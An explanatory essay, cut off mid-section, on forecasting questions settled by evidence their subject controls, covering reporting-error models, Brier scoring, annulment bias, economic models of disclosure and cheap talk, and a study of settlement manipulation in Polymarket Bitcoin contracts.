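# Forecasts settled by evidence that their subject controls

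## How a forecast is settled, and what it measures when its subject supplies the evidence

Forecasters estimate the probability that something will happen by a stated date, and someone later checks what happened and grades their estimates. Checking is easy when thousands of people can see the result, as with an election or a hurricane, but harder when the forecast is about an organization that publishes the evidence itself.

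Suppose a parcel company pledges that half of its vans will be electric by December 31, 2028. A forecasting site asks whether the company will meet the pledge, and will settle the question using the company's own annual report, due the following April. Several hundred people give probabilities. In April the company reports that 51% of its vans are electric, though nobody outside the company has counted them. The site closes the question as a Yes, and everyone who gave a high probability gains points.

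The parcel company is the subject of this forecast, meaning the company, government or person that the forecast is about. The resolution is the site's decision that the answer is Yes. Sites use resolutions to score forecasters, and markets use them to pay traders. The annual report is the resolution source, which is the document, dataset or body that a question names as deciding its resolution. Markets that run on a blockchain also need an oracle, a mechanism that supplies the market with the answer to a real-world question.

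Annulment here means closing a question without a result, so that no forecast on it counts. It covers two labels used by the forecasting site Metaculus. The site marks a question Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, for instance because an expected data source has disappeared, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't cover them.

The wording of a question matters as much as its source. An event-based question resolves Yes if something happened by the deadline, even if this becomes known only later, while a confirmation-based question requires that someone publicly confirmed it by the deadline. If the parcel company passes the halfway mark on December 20 and publishes the figure in April, "Will half the vans be electric by December 31?" resolves Yes, but "Will the company announce by December 31 that half its vans are electric?" resolves No. Metaculus' *Question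 writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively that the criteria were or were not met, a test they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Both van questions pass this test, even though their answers differ.

Question writers mostly want to forecast the event itself rather than a source's report of it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators ask whether a question is about what the named source reports or the "true answer," and the site assumes the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise. The checklist also warns against questions that depend on particular people saying particular words, since people under pressure tend to speak vaguely. The essay *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* also favors the true answer, and gives the example of a question meant to forecast COVID-19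 cases in the first half of 2020 that ends up forecasting how fast governments roll out tests.

There are good reasons to settle a question by an announcement. Anyone can check whether an announcement exists, and forecasters like to know exactly what will count. One commenter under the essay argued that the harm from uncertain resolutions outweighs the gain from more correct ones. Event-based wording also removes only the deadline on disclosure. If only the company holds the van register, a question about vans still can't be settled until the company releases its figure.

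### Kinds of control

A subject can affect how a question comes out at several separate points.

- The event. The company decides how many vans to buy. This is harmless to forecasting, since predicting what an organization will do is often the whole point of the question.
- The measurement. The company counts its own vans, from a register nobody else holds, and may count badly or on a flattering day.
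- The definition. After the fact, it can decide that plug-in hybrids are electric, or that subcontractors' vans are not part of the fleet.
- The timing of disclosure. A good figure can come out before the deadline and a bad one after it.
- Silence. The company may publish no figure at all.
- The choice of checker. It may buy assurance, a paid outside check of a published report and the counterpart of a financial audit. Or it may admit an outside reviewer, a body that examines a company's claims with access to some non-public evidence. In both arrangements the company may pick the checker and limit what the checker sees.

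A subject can have some of these powers without the others. For example, a drug company can decide when to publish a trial, even though it cannot decide whether its drug works.

Insider trading is a different problem. An employee who has seen the van register and bets on Yes is using private knowledge, and the bet pushes the odds toward the eventual resolution without altering it. (If the employee also writes the annual report, the two problems meet.)

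Tampering by third parties is a separate problem, in which an outsider with money at stake changes the event or corrupts the source. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, notes that an oracle can faithfully report a data source that somebody is manipulating, and cites evidence consistent with this in short-duration Bitcoin markets. Metaculus' guidelines discourage questions that would tempt anyone into harmful or illegal interference. Control by the subject requires neither a bet nor bad intent, since a company that has never heard of the forecasting site can skew a resolution by routinely announcing good news and withholding the rest.

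### A model of reporting

Three numbers are enough to describe the basic situation. Let q be the probability that the event happens. Let s be the reporting rate, the probability that the resolution source says the event happened, given that it did. Let f be the false-report rate, the probability that the source says it happened, given that it did not. A Yes can then come about in two ways, through a true report or a false one, and its total probability is

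r = qs + (1 − q)f.

If q = 0.60, s = 0.70 and f = 0.05, then out of 100 such pledges, companies keep 60 and report 42 of those. They break 40 and report 2 of them as kept. That makes 44 Yes resolutions, so r = 0.44.

Each kind of control affects q, s or f. Buying vans changes q. Withholding a figure, or publishing it after the deadline of a confirmation-based question, lowers s. A stretched definition raises f, and a strict checker lowers it. The choice between event-based and confirmation-based wording also affects s. Suppose the company would eventually confirm a success in 90% of cases, but before the deadline in only 70%. With the same q, the forecast should be 44% for the confirmation-based question and 56% for the event-based one.

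Epidemiologists have long used this formula, with a disease as the "event" and a positive test as the "report". The test's sensitivity is s, and its specificity is 1 − f. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace the formula's use for correcting disease counts to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Machine learning researchers also use it to train models on wrongly labeled data, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a version in which the error rates differ from case to case. That version suits companies better than one with fixed rates because a company's s and f, unlike a blood test's, will probably shift with what the company stands to gain.

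The subject can also read the forecast and react to it. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) models markets in which the outcome depends partly on the price, because people see the price and act on it. A company that sees a 44% forecast about itself might make an announcement sooner. The arithmetic below leaves out this effect and holds q, s and f fixed.

### The forecast that scores best

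Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the answer is Yes and 0.36 if it is No. Some sites add the squares for both answers, which doubles the score. On Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page, a 70% forecast of something that happened scores 0.18, while the single-answer version used here gives 0.09.

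The Brier score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. But the probability in question is that of the recorded outcome. If the site records a Yes with probability r, then a forecast of p has an expected score of

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = r(1 − r) + (p − r)².

A forecaster cannot change the r(1 − r) part, and the other part is zero only when p equals r. With r = 0.44, stating 44% gives an expected score of 0.2464, and stating 60% gives 0.2720. So a forecaster who correctly believes that the pledge has a 60% chance, and says so, scores 0.0256 worse per question on average than one who states 44%.

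*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) scored several AI models on 1,499 questions about late 2025. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, a gap of 0.015. On questions like the van pledge, the penalty for forecasting what happens in the world, rather than how the question will be settled, would be larger than that gap.

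Weather forecasters have had the same problem with imperfect instruments and observers. Ferro (2017) writes in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that proper scoring rules "favour good forecasts of observations rather than of truth." He adds that scores then vary with the quality of the observations, which can hide real changes in skill. Suppose the companies in the example become more candid and s rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A forecaster who keeps stating 60% will see their expected score improve from 0.272 to 0.248 without having learned anything.

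Whether the mismatch hurts the forecasters or the asker depends on whether the forecasters anticipate it. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question misaligned when its literal wording differs from what the asker cares about, and describes a tradeoff between harm to forecasters and harm to the asker. In the van example, forecasters who know the company's habits state 44% and protect their scores, but a reader who wanted to know about vans gets a number 16 percentage points too low. Forecasters who don't know those habits give that reader the right number and score worse as a result.

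### Reading the forecast backward, and reading silence

A reader who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by turning the formula around:

q = (r − f)/(s − f).

With r = 0.44, s = 0.70 and f = 0.05, the formula gives 0.60. It gives no result if s equals f, because the source is then as likely to announce success after a failure as after a success, and its announcements carry no information about the outcome.

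But nobody outside the company knows s. If it could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with f still at 0.05, a forecast of 44% fits an event probability anywhere from 46% to 87%. The false-report rate matters less in this example. With s at 0.70, raising f from 0 to 0.10 lowers the event probability only from 63% to 57%. If s is 0.40 and f is lower than that, the chance of a Yes cannot reach 44%, and Edwards and colleagues note that ruling out such impossible combinations narrows the range a little.

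Epidemiologists estimate a test's error rates from a validation study, in which researchers use a better test to establish each person's true condition. Even then, the correction can be imprecise. In a worked example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant survey participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors cut the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people. They think the lack of good information about sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the method. For company pledges, a validation study would need a set of pledges whose truth outsiders had established independently, and a subject with sole access to the evidence can prevent that.

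The absence of a Yes is also evidence in the model. Of the 100 pledges, 56 produce no Yes, and the company kept its pledge in 18 of those 56, so the event's probability falls from 60% to 32% when no Yes arrives. (The complement, the 68% chance that a negative result is right, is called the negative predictive value in medical statistics, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* derives it from the same quantities.) A Yes is much stronger evidence and raises the probability to 95%. The model groups open admissions of failure with silence. An admission would lower the probability further, and silence alone would then leave it somewhat above 32%.

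The next table shows what a forecast of 44% implies about the event at different reporting rates, assuming the forecast correctly predicts the reports. The false-report rate is 0.05 throughout.

| Reporting rate | Event probability behind a 44% forecast | Event probability once no Yes has come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 8% |

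As the right-hand column shows, a site that resolves silence as No will be right more than nine times in ten about a candid company, but wrong most of the time about a secretive one whose forecasts looked identical. Bosse and colleagues found a similar problem when they had AI agents resolve their questions. A lack of news is decent evidence that a prominent event didn't happen, but not for obscure technical or bureaucratic matters, and some of their agents made mistakes by treating an empty search as a No. The share of electric vans in a parcel fleet is closer to an obscure matter than to a prominent event.

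### What annulment does to a record

When the subject supplies no evidence, a site can annul the question instead of settling it as No. This is fairer to the individual forecaster, but it can distort the record as a whole.

Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. For their own automatically written questions they estimate about 4%, based on a hand-checked sample of 100, of which an expert judged that 3 needed annulling. The uncertainty range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the comparison with Metaculus is loose. All 3 lacked the data needed to settle them. A government shutdown had stopped the collection of one dataset, and in the other 2 cases the admissible sources did not publish the required figure. The automated resolver identified only 1 of the 3 and resolved the others as Yes or No. The 8% covers annulments of every cause, so it doesn't show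 how many were caused by the subject of the forecast.

Random annulments would only shrink the sample, but a subject can make annulment depend on the answer. The parcel company might drop the electric share from its annual report in a year when the share is embarrassing, leaving the site with no source. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent and asks authors in its guidelines to write fallback criteria in advance, but neither measure helps when the company has the only register.

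Suppose q is 0.60, companies otherwise report truthfully, and half of the would-be No cases are annulled. Out of 100 questions, 60 resolve Yes, 20 resolve No, and 20 are annulled, so Yes makes up 75% of the 80 scored cases. A forecaster who stated 60% every time was exactly right about the world but looks too cautious on this record. One who stated 75% every time looks perfectly calibrated and beats the first forecaster by 0.0225 per scored question.

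In the extreme case, every question that would have resolved No is annulled instead. Metaculus warns about questions that can realistically end only as Yes or Annulled, because they bias forecasts and create bad incentives. The best-scoring forecast on such a question is 100%, whatever the true chance of a Yes.

Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, can also split the payout evenly between Yes and No. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) lists "UNKNOWN/50–50" among the market's ordinary final values, beside Yes and No. If the 20 vanished cases were settled this way, a share paying one dollar on Yes would be worth 70 cents on average. That is closer to the true 60 than the annulling site's 75, but still too high.

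Statisticians have studied the general problem of grading forecasts only on cases selected by their outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made ideal use of the available information with one who always guessed far too high. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had the lower mean squared error, 0.67 against 6.96. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the one who guessed too high had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

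*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the outcomes within each group. This works when all the outcomes are recorded, but it cannot correct for selective annulment, because the annulled No cases are missing from every group. Keeping annulled questions in the record would help. If 60 questions resolved Yes, 20 resolved No and 20 were annulled, a reader would at least know that the true frequency lies between 60% and 80%.

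The same filtering can happen before anyone writes a question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined question sets that researchers build from news archives to test AI forecasters on past events. News rarely covers things that, as expected, did not happen, and a company that shuts down early in the year leaves few articles from which to write questions about its later results. They recommend limiting such tests to questions for which every possible answer can be verified at grading time, which would exclude a question about a pledge that a company will mention only if it succeeds.

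### Correcting the score, and what calibration is worth

If the error rates are known, a site can correct the score itself. Ferro worked this out for weather forecasts. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, did it for people answering questions whose true answers the organizer cannot see. For the Brier score, their correction replaces the usual penalties with

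- ((1 − f)(1 − p)² − (1 − s)p²)/(s − f) when the source reports a Yes, and
- (sp² − f(1 − p)²)/(s − f) when it does not.

Averaged over the source's mistakes, the unwanted terms cancel, and the expected score is the one that the forecast would have earned against the truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the same property for a plan to score predictions about which scientific studies will replicate. In the van example, the correction reverses the ranking by exactly the margin that the reports had created:

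| Expected score | Stating 44% | Stating 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Against the company's reports | 0.2464 | 0.2720 |
| Corrected, with s and f known | 0.2656 | 0.2400 |

The correction depends on knowing s and f accurately. If the site uses 0.90 for s when the true value is 0.70, the corrected score rewards a forecast of 46%, which is barely better than no correction. Liu and Chen also show that the corrected score gets noisier as s and f get closer to each other.

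An organizer who doesn't know the reporters' error rates can estimate them from how often several reporters agree on the same tasks. This requires that the reporters err independently and that the organizer knows whether Yes or No is more often the true answer. Without that knowledge, the organizer can't distinguish honest reporters from reporters who reverse every answer, because both groups agree among themselves equally often. The method doesn't work when a single company reports on its own vans, because there are no other reporters to compare it with.

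The source's mistakes must also be independent of the forecast, given the truth. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, found that this assumption generally fails for its threshold events. It switched to a different estimator, which is unbiased but no longer proper. The assumption looks doubtful for companies too. Forecasters read the same press releases that a company's report later draws on, so a boastful company may inflate both the forecast and the report.

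This limits what a good track record can prove. Forecasters are calibrated when, for example, about 44% of the events they give a 44% chance happen. Bosse and colleagues, like most evaluators, measure this by comparing the average forecast in each group with the share of Yes resolutions. Suppose two companies both have a false-report rate of 0.05. The candid one keeps 46% of its pledges and reports 90% of its successes, while the secretive one keeps 87% of its pledges and reports half of its successes. A forecaster who gives every pledge by either company a 44% chance will see 44% of them resolve Yes, and so will appear perfectly calibrated. But anyone who reads that 44% as the chance that the vans are on the road is off by 2 points for the candid company and by 43 for the secretive one. Scoring more years of forecasts against the same reports would never reveal these errors.

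## Models of when a self-interested party tells the truth

Forecast scores can't show how candid a company is, but economic theory offers some predictions. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled what a party will reveal when it knows more than its audience and cares what the audience thinks. The best-known early result is that, under certain conditions, a purely selfish party discloses everything, which is encouraging for anyone who settles forecasts from a company's own reports.

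### Why silence unravels

Suppose the electric share of parcel companies' van fleets is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each company knows its own share, can publish a checkable count for free, and wants to look as green as possible.

If readers assume that a silent company is average, they will estimate that 50% of its vans are electric. Every company above 50% then does better by publishing its figure. Once readers notice that only companies between 0 and 50% are still silent, they will lower their estimate to 25%. Companies between 25% and 50% then publish too, and the estimate falls to 12.5%. As this repeats, the seventh estimate is below 1%. In the end, only a company with no electric vans has nothing to gain from publishing.

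*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes that hold from 0 to 100 apples to illustrate what economists call unraveling. The seller may be vague but can't lie. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a box should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven."

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the facts support. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's incentives is also right on average, so the buyer's opinion is never too high either.

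For forecasts, unraveling would mean a reporting rate of 1 and a false-report rate of 0, so a site could resolve a question as No whenever the subject stayed silent and never make a mistake.

### What unraveling requires

In these models, the party's statements have to be checkable. Grossman's example is a diamond seller who guarantees the weight in writing, so that the buyer can return the stone if an objective party finds it lighter. A van count is checkable if somebody is allowed into the depots to verify it.

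Disclosure also has to be free. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers the case where it isn't, following a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia. A company then publishes only if the gain in its reputation exceeds the cost. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 percentage points of perceived greenness, perhaps because rivals learn something from the fleet data. Then every company below 20% stays silent, and readers assume that a silent company is 10% green. A company at exactly 20% is indifferent, because publishing would also leave it with 10% after subtracting the cost. At a cost of 50 points or more, no company publishes.

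The audience has to assume the worst about anything the company leaves out. The next section covers laboratory experiments that test whether people do this. The audience that matters here is whoever the company wants to impress, such as customers and lenders. A forecasting site that annuls a question when the company is silent adds no pressure to disclose.

Readers must also be able to take in everything the company could publish. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, and the salesman presents the most favorable ones. A skeptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but doesn't learn how bad they are. So a company that tracks thirty environmental measures and has room for five in its annual report may leave out its share of electric vans, and skeptical readers can infer only that this figure is no more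 favorable than the five reported.

Finally, everyone must know that the company has the evidence. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests another model in which the amount of data is random and can't be checked, but doesn't pursue it.

### When the company might have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold news whose disclosure would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

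Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of all companies have no evidence about theirs. Those companies must stay silent, and they can't prove that they have nothing to show. A company with evidence publishes it if its quality is above some threshold T. A company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T must equal the average quality of all the silent companies.

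The silent companies come in two groups. Those with no evidence are half of the total, and their quality averages 1/2. Those hiding a result below T are T/2 of the total, and their quality averages T/2. Therefore

T = (1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).

Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So companies that know their quality is below 0.41 stay silent. Out of 1,000 companies, 500 have no evidence and about 207 withhold theirs. The average quality of these 707 is 0.41, which is why a company that knows it is below that level prefers to stay silent.

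For any probability p that a company has no evidence, the same calculation gives a threshold of √p / (1 + √p), and the share of companies that stay silent is √p.

| Chance of having no evidence | Threshold for publishing | Silent companies, as a share of all | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
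| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

Even slight doubt about whether companies have evidence allows some to withhold it. If only 1 company in 100 has no evidence, 10 in 100 stay silent. As the doubt disappears, so does the silence, and *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the Grossman and Milgrom result as the limiting case of Dye's model.

Suppose a forecast question asks whether a company's quality is above 0.5, and half of companies have no evidence. Every company that has evidence of success publishes it, so the reporting rate for successes is 50%, and no company makes a false report. When a company is silent, there is a 35% chance that the true answer is Yes. The companies that withhold evidence have all failed, so a rule that treats silence as No is wrong only about successful companies that have no evidence.

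*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) also models this burden on honest companies. The audience doesn't know how much data a sender has, and it doubts senders with little data even when they are telling the truth. A small parcel company without a fleet-tracking system might be in this position.

In a model by Schaefer (2022), more frequent leaks can make a company either less or more likely to hide information. They make information harder to hide, but they also make investors think better of a company about which nothing has leaked, so hiding is more rewarding when it succeeds.

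Smith considers Dye's model appropriate for drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict, but wonders how a firm could fail to know anything useful about its own earnings. It would be similarly odd for a parcel company not to know how many vans it has, though it may lack a count that outsiders would believe, which has the same effect in the model. Smith also notes that managers release bad news more often than these models can explain. They may be protecting a reputation for candor or avoiding lawsuits.

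Being able to hide bad results can also change what a company does. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives an example with two projects. One is certain to be worth 4, and the other is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, so 3 on average. The manager cares only about how much observers think the project is worth, and he may or may not receive proof of the result before they form their opinion. If observers expect the safe project, he does better by secretly switching to the risky one. He can show proof if the result is 6 and say nothing if it is 0, in which case observers still believe the project is worth 4.

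Observers anticipate this. When the manager has at most an even chance of getting proof, he chooses the risky project in the only equilibrium, and his expected payoff drops from 4 to 3. Across all versions of the model, the loss can approach half of the best achievable payoff.

This affects the arithmetic in the previous section, which treated the event probability and the reporting rate as separate numbers. A question on whether the project's value will exceed 5 has a 0% chance of a Yes under the safe project and 50% under the risky one. Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that a rival who can reveal the manager's results pushes him toward caution. His choice is efficient when he and the rival are equally likely to have proof.

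### Claims that nobody can check

In all of these models, a company can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If nobody can check a statement and lying costs nothing, economists call the statement cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that such statements can still convey something, but only in coarse categories. (The result holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, had to repair part of the proof.)

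Suppose a parcel company wants readers to believe its share of electric vans is 10 points higher than it is. It doesn't want a bigger exaggeration than that, perhaps because it will have to live up to the claim. It can't credibly state its exact share, because if readers believed the figure, the company would add 10 points. But it can credibly say "low" or "high" if "low" means 0 to 30% and "high" means 30 to 100%. Readers will then estimate the midpoint, 15% or 65%. A company at exactly 30% wants them to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates, so it is indifferent. Companies below 30% prefer "low" and companies above it prefer "high," so neither group wants to lie. A third category isn't possible with a bias this large.

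With a bias of only 2 points, the company can use up to five categories, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64%. Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the general rule that neighboring categories differ in width by four times the bias. When the company wants to look better than it is, the categories get wider toward the top, so its most flattering claims are the least precise. Readers can tell whether half of the company's vans are electric from every category except the one from 36 to 64%. Even this small bias therefore leaves them unsure about companies close to the halfway mark.

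With a bias of 25 points or more, the company's statements carry no information. The same is true if the company always wants the highest possible estimate, since it would make whichever claim impresses readers most, regardless of the facts. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible if both sides want the same thing, but talking is useless if their interests are directly opposed.

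*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes checkable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. Most corporate claims probably fall between them. A company could be sued for giving a false van count, but not for saying "we are a leader in clean delivery".

Grossman suggests using warranties when claims are too hard to check. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but can tell whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a statement about quality. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, a rational buyer will suspect that the quality is poor. In the van example, a customer who can't count the vans might ask for a refund if the company's fuel purchases don't fall.

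### Paying for inspections

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, an investor funds an entrepreneur and can learn the project's profit only by paying for an audit. The entrepreneur would like to report a low profit and keep the difference. If audits can't be random, the best arrangement resembles a loan. The entrepreneur owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the entrepreneur claims to be unable to pay it.

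So the investor spends money only on checking reports that an entrepreneur might want to fake. For corporate pledges, those are claims of success. A company has little reason to admit falsely that it missed its target, so a forecasting site can usually accept the admission without checking it.

An inspector doesn't have to check every claim of success. A company will report truthfully if the probability of an audit, multiplied by the penalty for a false report, is greater than the gain from lying. Suppose that reporting 51% instead of the true 45% saves the parcel company $2 million on a loan with an environmental target. With a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. If audits catch only three-quarters of false reports, the penalty has to exceed about $27 million. And if the company can't pay more than $5 million, the chance of an audit has to be above 40%, even if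 audits catch every false report.

These figures assume that a company keeps the gain even if an auditor catches it. If it has to give the $2 million back, the first figure falls to $18 million.

If the threat of an audit keeps every company honest, audits cost money and find nothing, so an inspector who is free to stop auditing will be tempted to. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and catching a false report is worth $500,000 to the inspector. Then audits are worthwhile only if more than 10% of the reports are false. Unless the inspector commits to auditing in advance, some lying will persist.

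Forecasting sites typically have no right to audit a company or fine it for a false report, so they rely on outside penalties, such as those from securities law or angry customers. These penalties usually target false statements, so a company can often avoid them by saying nothing. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models the less common case of a seller who owes damages if buyers later discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value.

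### Traders who can change the outcome

So far the company has cared about its reputation or its loans, not about the forecast itself. But on a prediction market, people who influence the outcome can also bet on it.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Each has a private signal, 0 or 1, about what the market is meant to predict. In the first stage they can trade, and in the second each casts a public vote of 0 or 1. The market pays out according to the average vote, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. Alice trades first, moving the price from its starting point of 1/2. Bob may or may not turn up to trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

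The market pays each trader for improving on the previous price. Under the version based on the Brier score, a trader earns the squared error of the old price minus the squared error of the new one. If Alice has pushed the price above 1/2, it pays her to vote 1 whatever her signal was. Bob then has two choices:

- vote 1, which makes the outcome 1, and move the price to 1. He earns (1 − p)², where p is the price Alice left.
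- vote 0, which makes the outcome 1/2, and move the price back to 1/2. He earns (p − 1/2)².

Bob prefers to join Alice if the price p is below 0.75 and to vote against her if it is above, and he is indifferent at 0.75. So if Alice expects Bob to trade and thinks his signal is probably 1, she sets the price at 0.75. When Bob trades, he joins her, and Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625.

Alice's price of 0.75 is the same however confident she is, so other people learn only which way she leaned. If Bob is unlikely enough to trade, she instead sets the price to her honest expectation of the outcome. For example, if she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, his chance of trading has to be below about 5%.

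When both of them trade, the final price matches the outcome perfectly, because they voted to make it match. A forecaster who copied that price would have a flawless record. Yet neither the price nor the outcome would reveal much about the signals, which were the reason to run a market at all. In the van example, Alice and Bob could be two managers who both influence the annual report and both have trading accounts. (The Coinbase earnings call, described later, involved an executive whose own words settled bets.)

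Chakraborty and Das gave their model only two players, with equal influence, to see how bad manipulation could get. They don't apply it to large elections, where one voter has almost no effect.

### Manipulating five-minute Bitcoin bets

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) gives detailed evidence of traders moving an outcome. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. It settled on an oracle's price at the moment the window closed. The oracle combines prices from many exchanges, but those prices stay close together over five minutes, so a large trade on the biggest exchange, Binance, can move the result.

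In their model, a manipulator buys the contract and can then buy Bitcoin itself just before the close. She does this only if the price has moved against her, since otherwise she will probably win anyway. She also can't do it in every window, because the more often other traders expect a manipulator, the less they read into a late purchase and the less it moves the price. Ordinary buyers of the contract bear the cost. In a numerical example, they pay 50 cents for a contract that wins 47% of the time, down from 50% without a manipulator.

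The data fit this account. After the contract was introduced, net order flow on Binance (the imbalance between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% higher than before. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that that part didn't reflect real news.

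Dai and colleagues label the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow as manipulated. When late trading in those windows went against a side that the market had given a 90 to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because a burst of honest selling would also make upsets more common.

They also identify 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that gained a total of $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. They selected these wallets partly for these profits, so the gain itself is weak evidence. The same wallets roughly broke even in all the other windows, which is stronger evidence. But the study infers manipulation from trading patterns and profits and doesn't observe anyone's intent.

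The best evidence that traders were not simply reacting to news came from a rule change. Dai and colleagues posted their first version on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from August 14 that average covered the last 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Just before the change, the extra order flow in near-even windows was still about 3.3 times as large as in other windows. It then became statistically undetectable, although traders reacting to real news would have had no reason to stop.

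The profits nearly disappeared too. Dai and colleagues apply the same selection rule to the 79 days before the change and find 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Those wallets made $8,000 in such windows over the first 79 days of 60-second averaging. A longer contract also seems to help. Late order flow rose by only about 7% with Polymarket's fifteen-minute version, which settled by the same rule as the original five-minute one.

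This study covers traders, not subjects in the sense used here. Bitcoin has no management that reports its price, and the manipulators had to spend money in a public market to move it. But companies can also compare the stake with what it takes to change the outcome. A trader with 50,000 contracts who can raise the chance of winning from 40% to 70% gains $15,000 on average, so moving the price is worthwhile if it costs less than that. For the parcel company, the stake might be the $2 million it would save on its loan. Against that, it would weigh the penalty it expects and the effort of changing the outcome, which could be as little as a meeting to redefine "electric."

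As in the Bitcoin market, the temptation should be greatest near the threshold. A company at 49% needs only a small adjustment to report success, while one at 20% would need an implausible one. Averaging could also help. If a question depends on the average of twelve monthly counts instead of the count on December 31, the company can't succeed by renting electric vans for one day. But averaging wouldn't correct for a looser definition of "electric", which would raise all twelve counts.

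## Experiments on disclosure and on who pays the auditor

The unraveling argument depends on the audience assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent. Economists can test this in a laboratory because they know what each silent person is hiding. They have also studied what happens to official pollution figures when factories or local officials lose control of the measurements.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

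Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the theory into a game for two players. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can show it to the receiver or say nothing, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the true number is. Under the payoffs that later experimenters copied from this game, the sender earns 110 points for a guess of 5, earns 57 for a guess of 3, and loses 29 for a guess of 1.

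If people reasoned as the theory assumes, every sender with a 2 or more would show it, and receivers would treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high after silence. The senders seem to have understood this, because when Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected receivers to guess, the senders' answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they hid.

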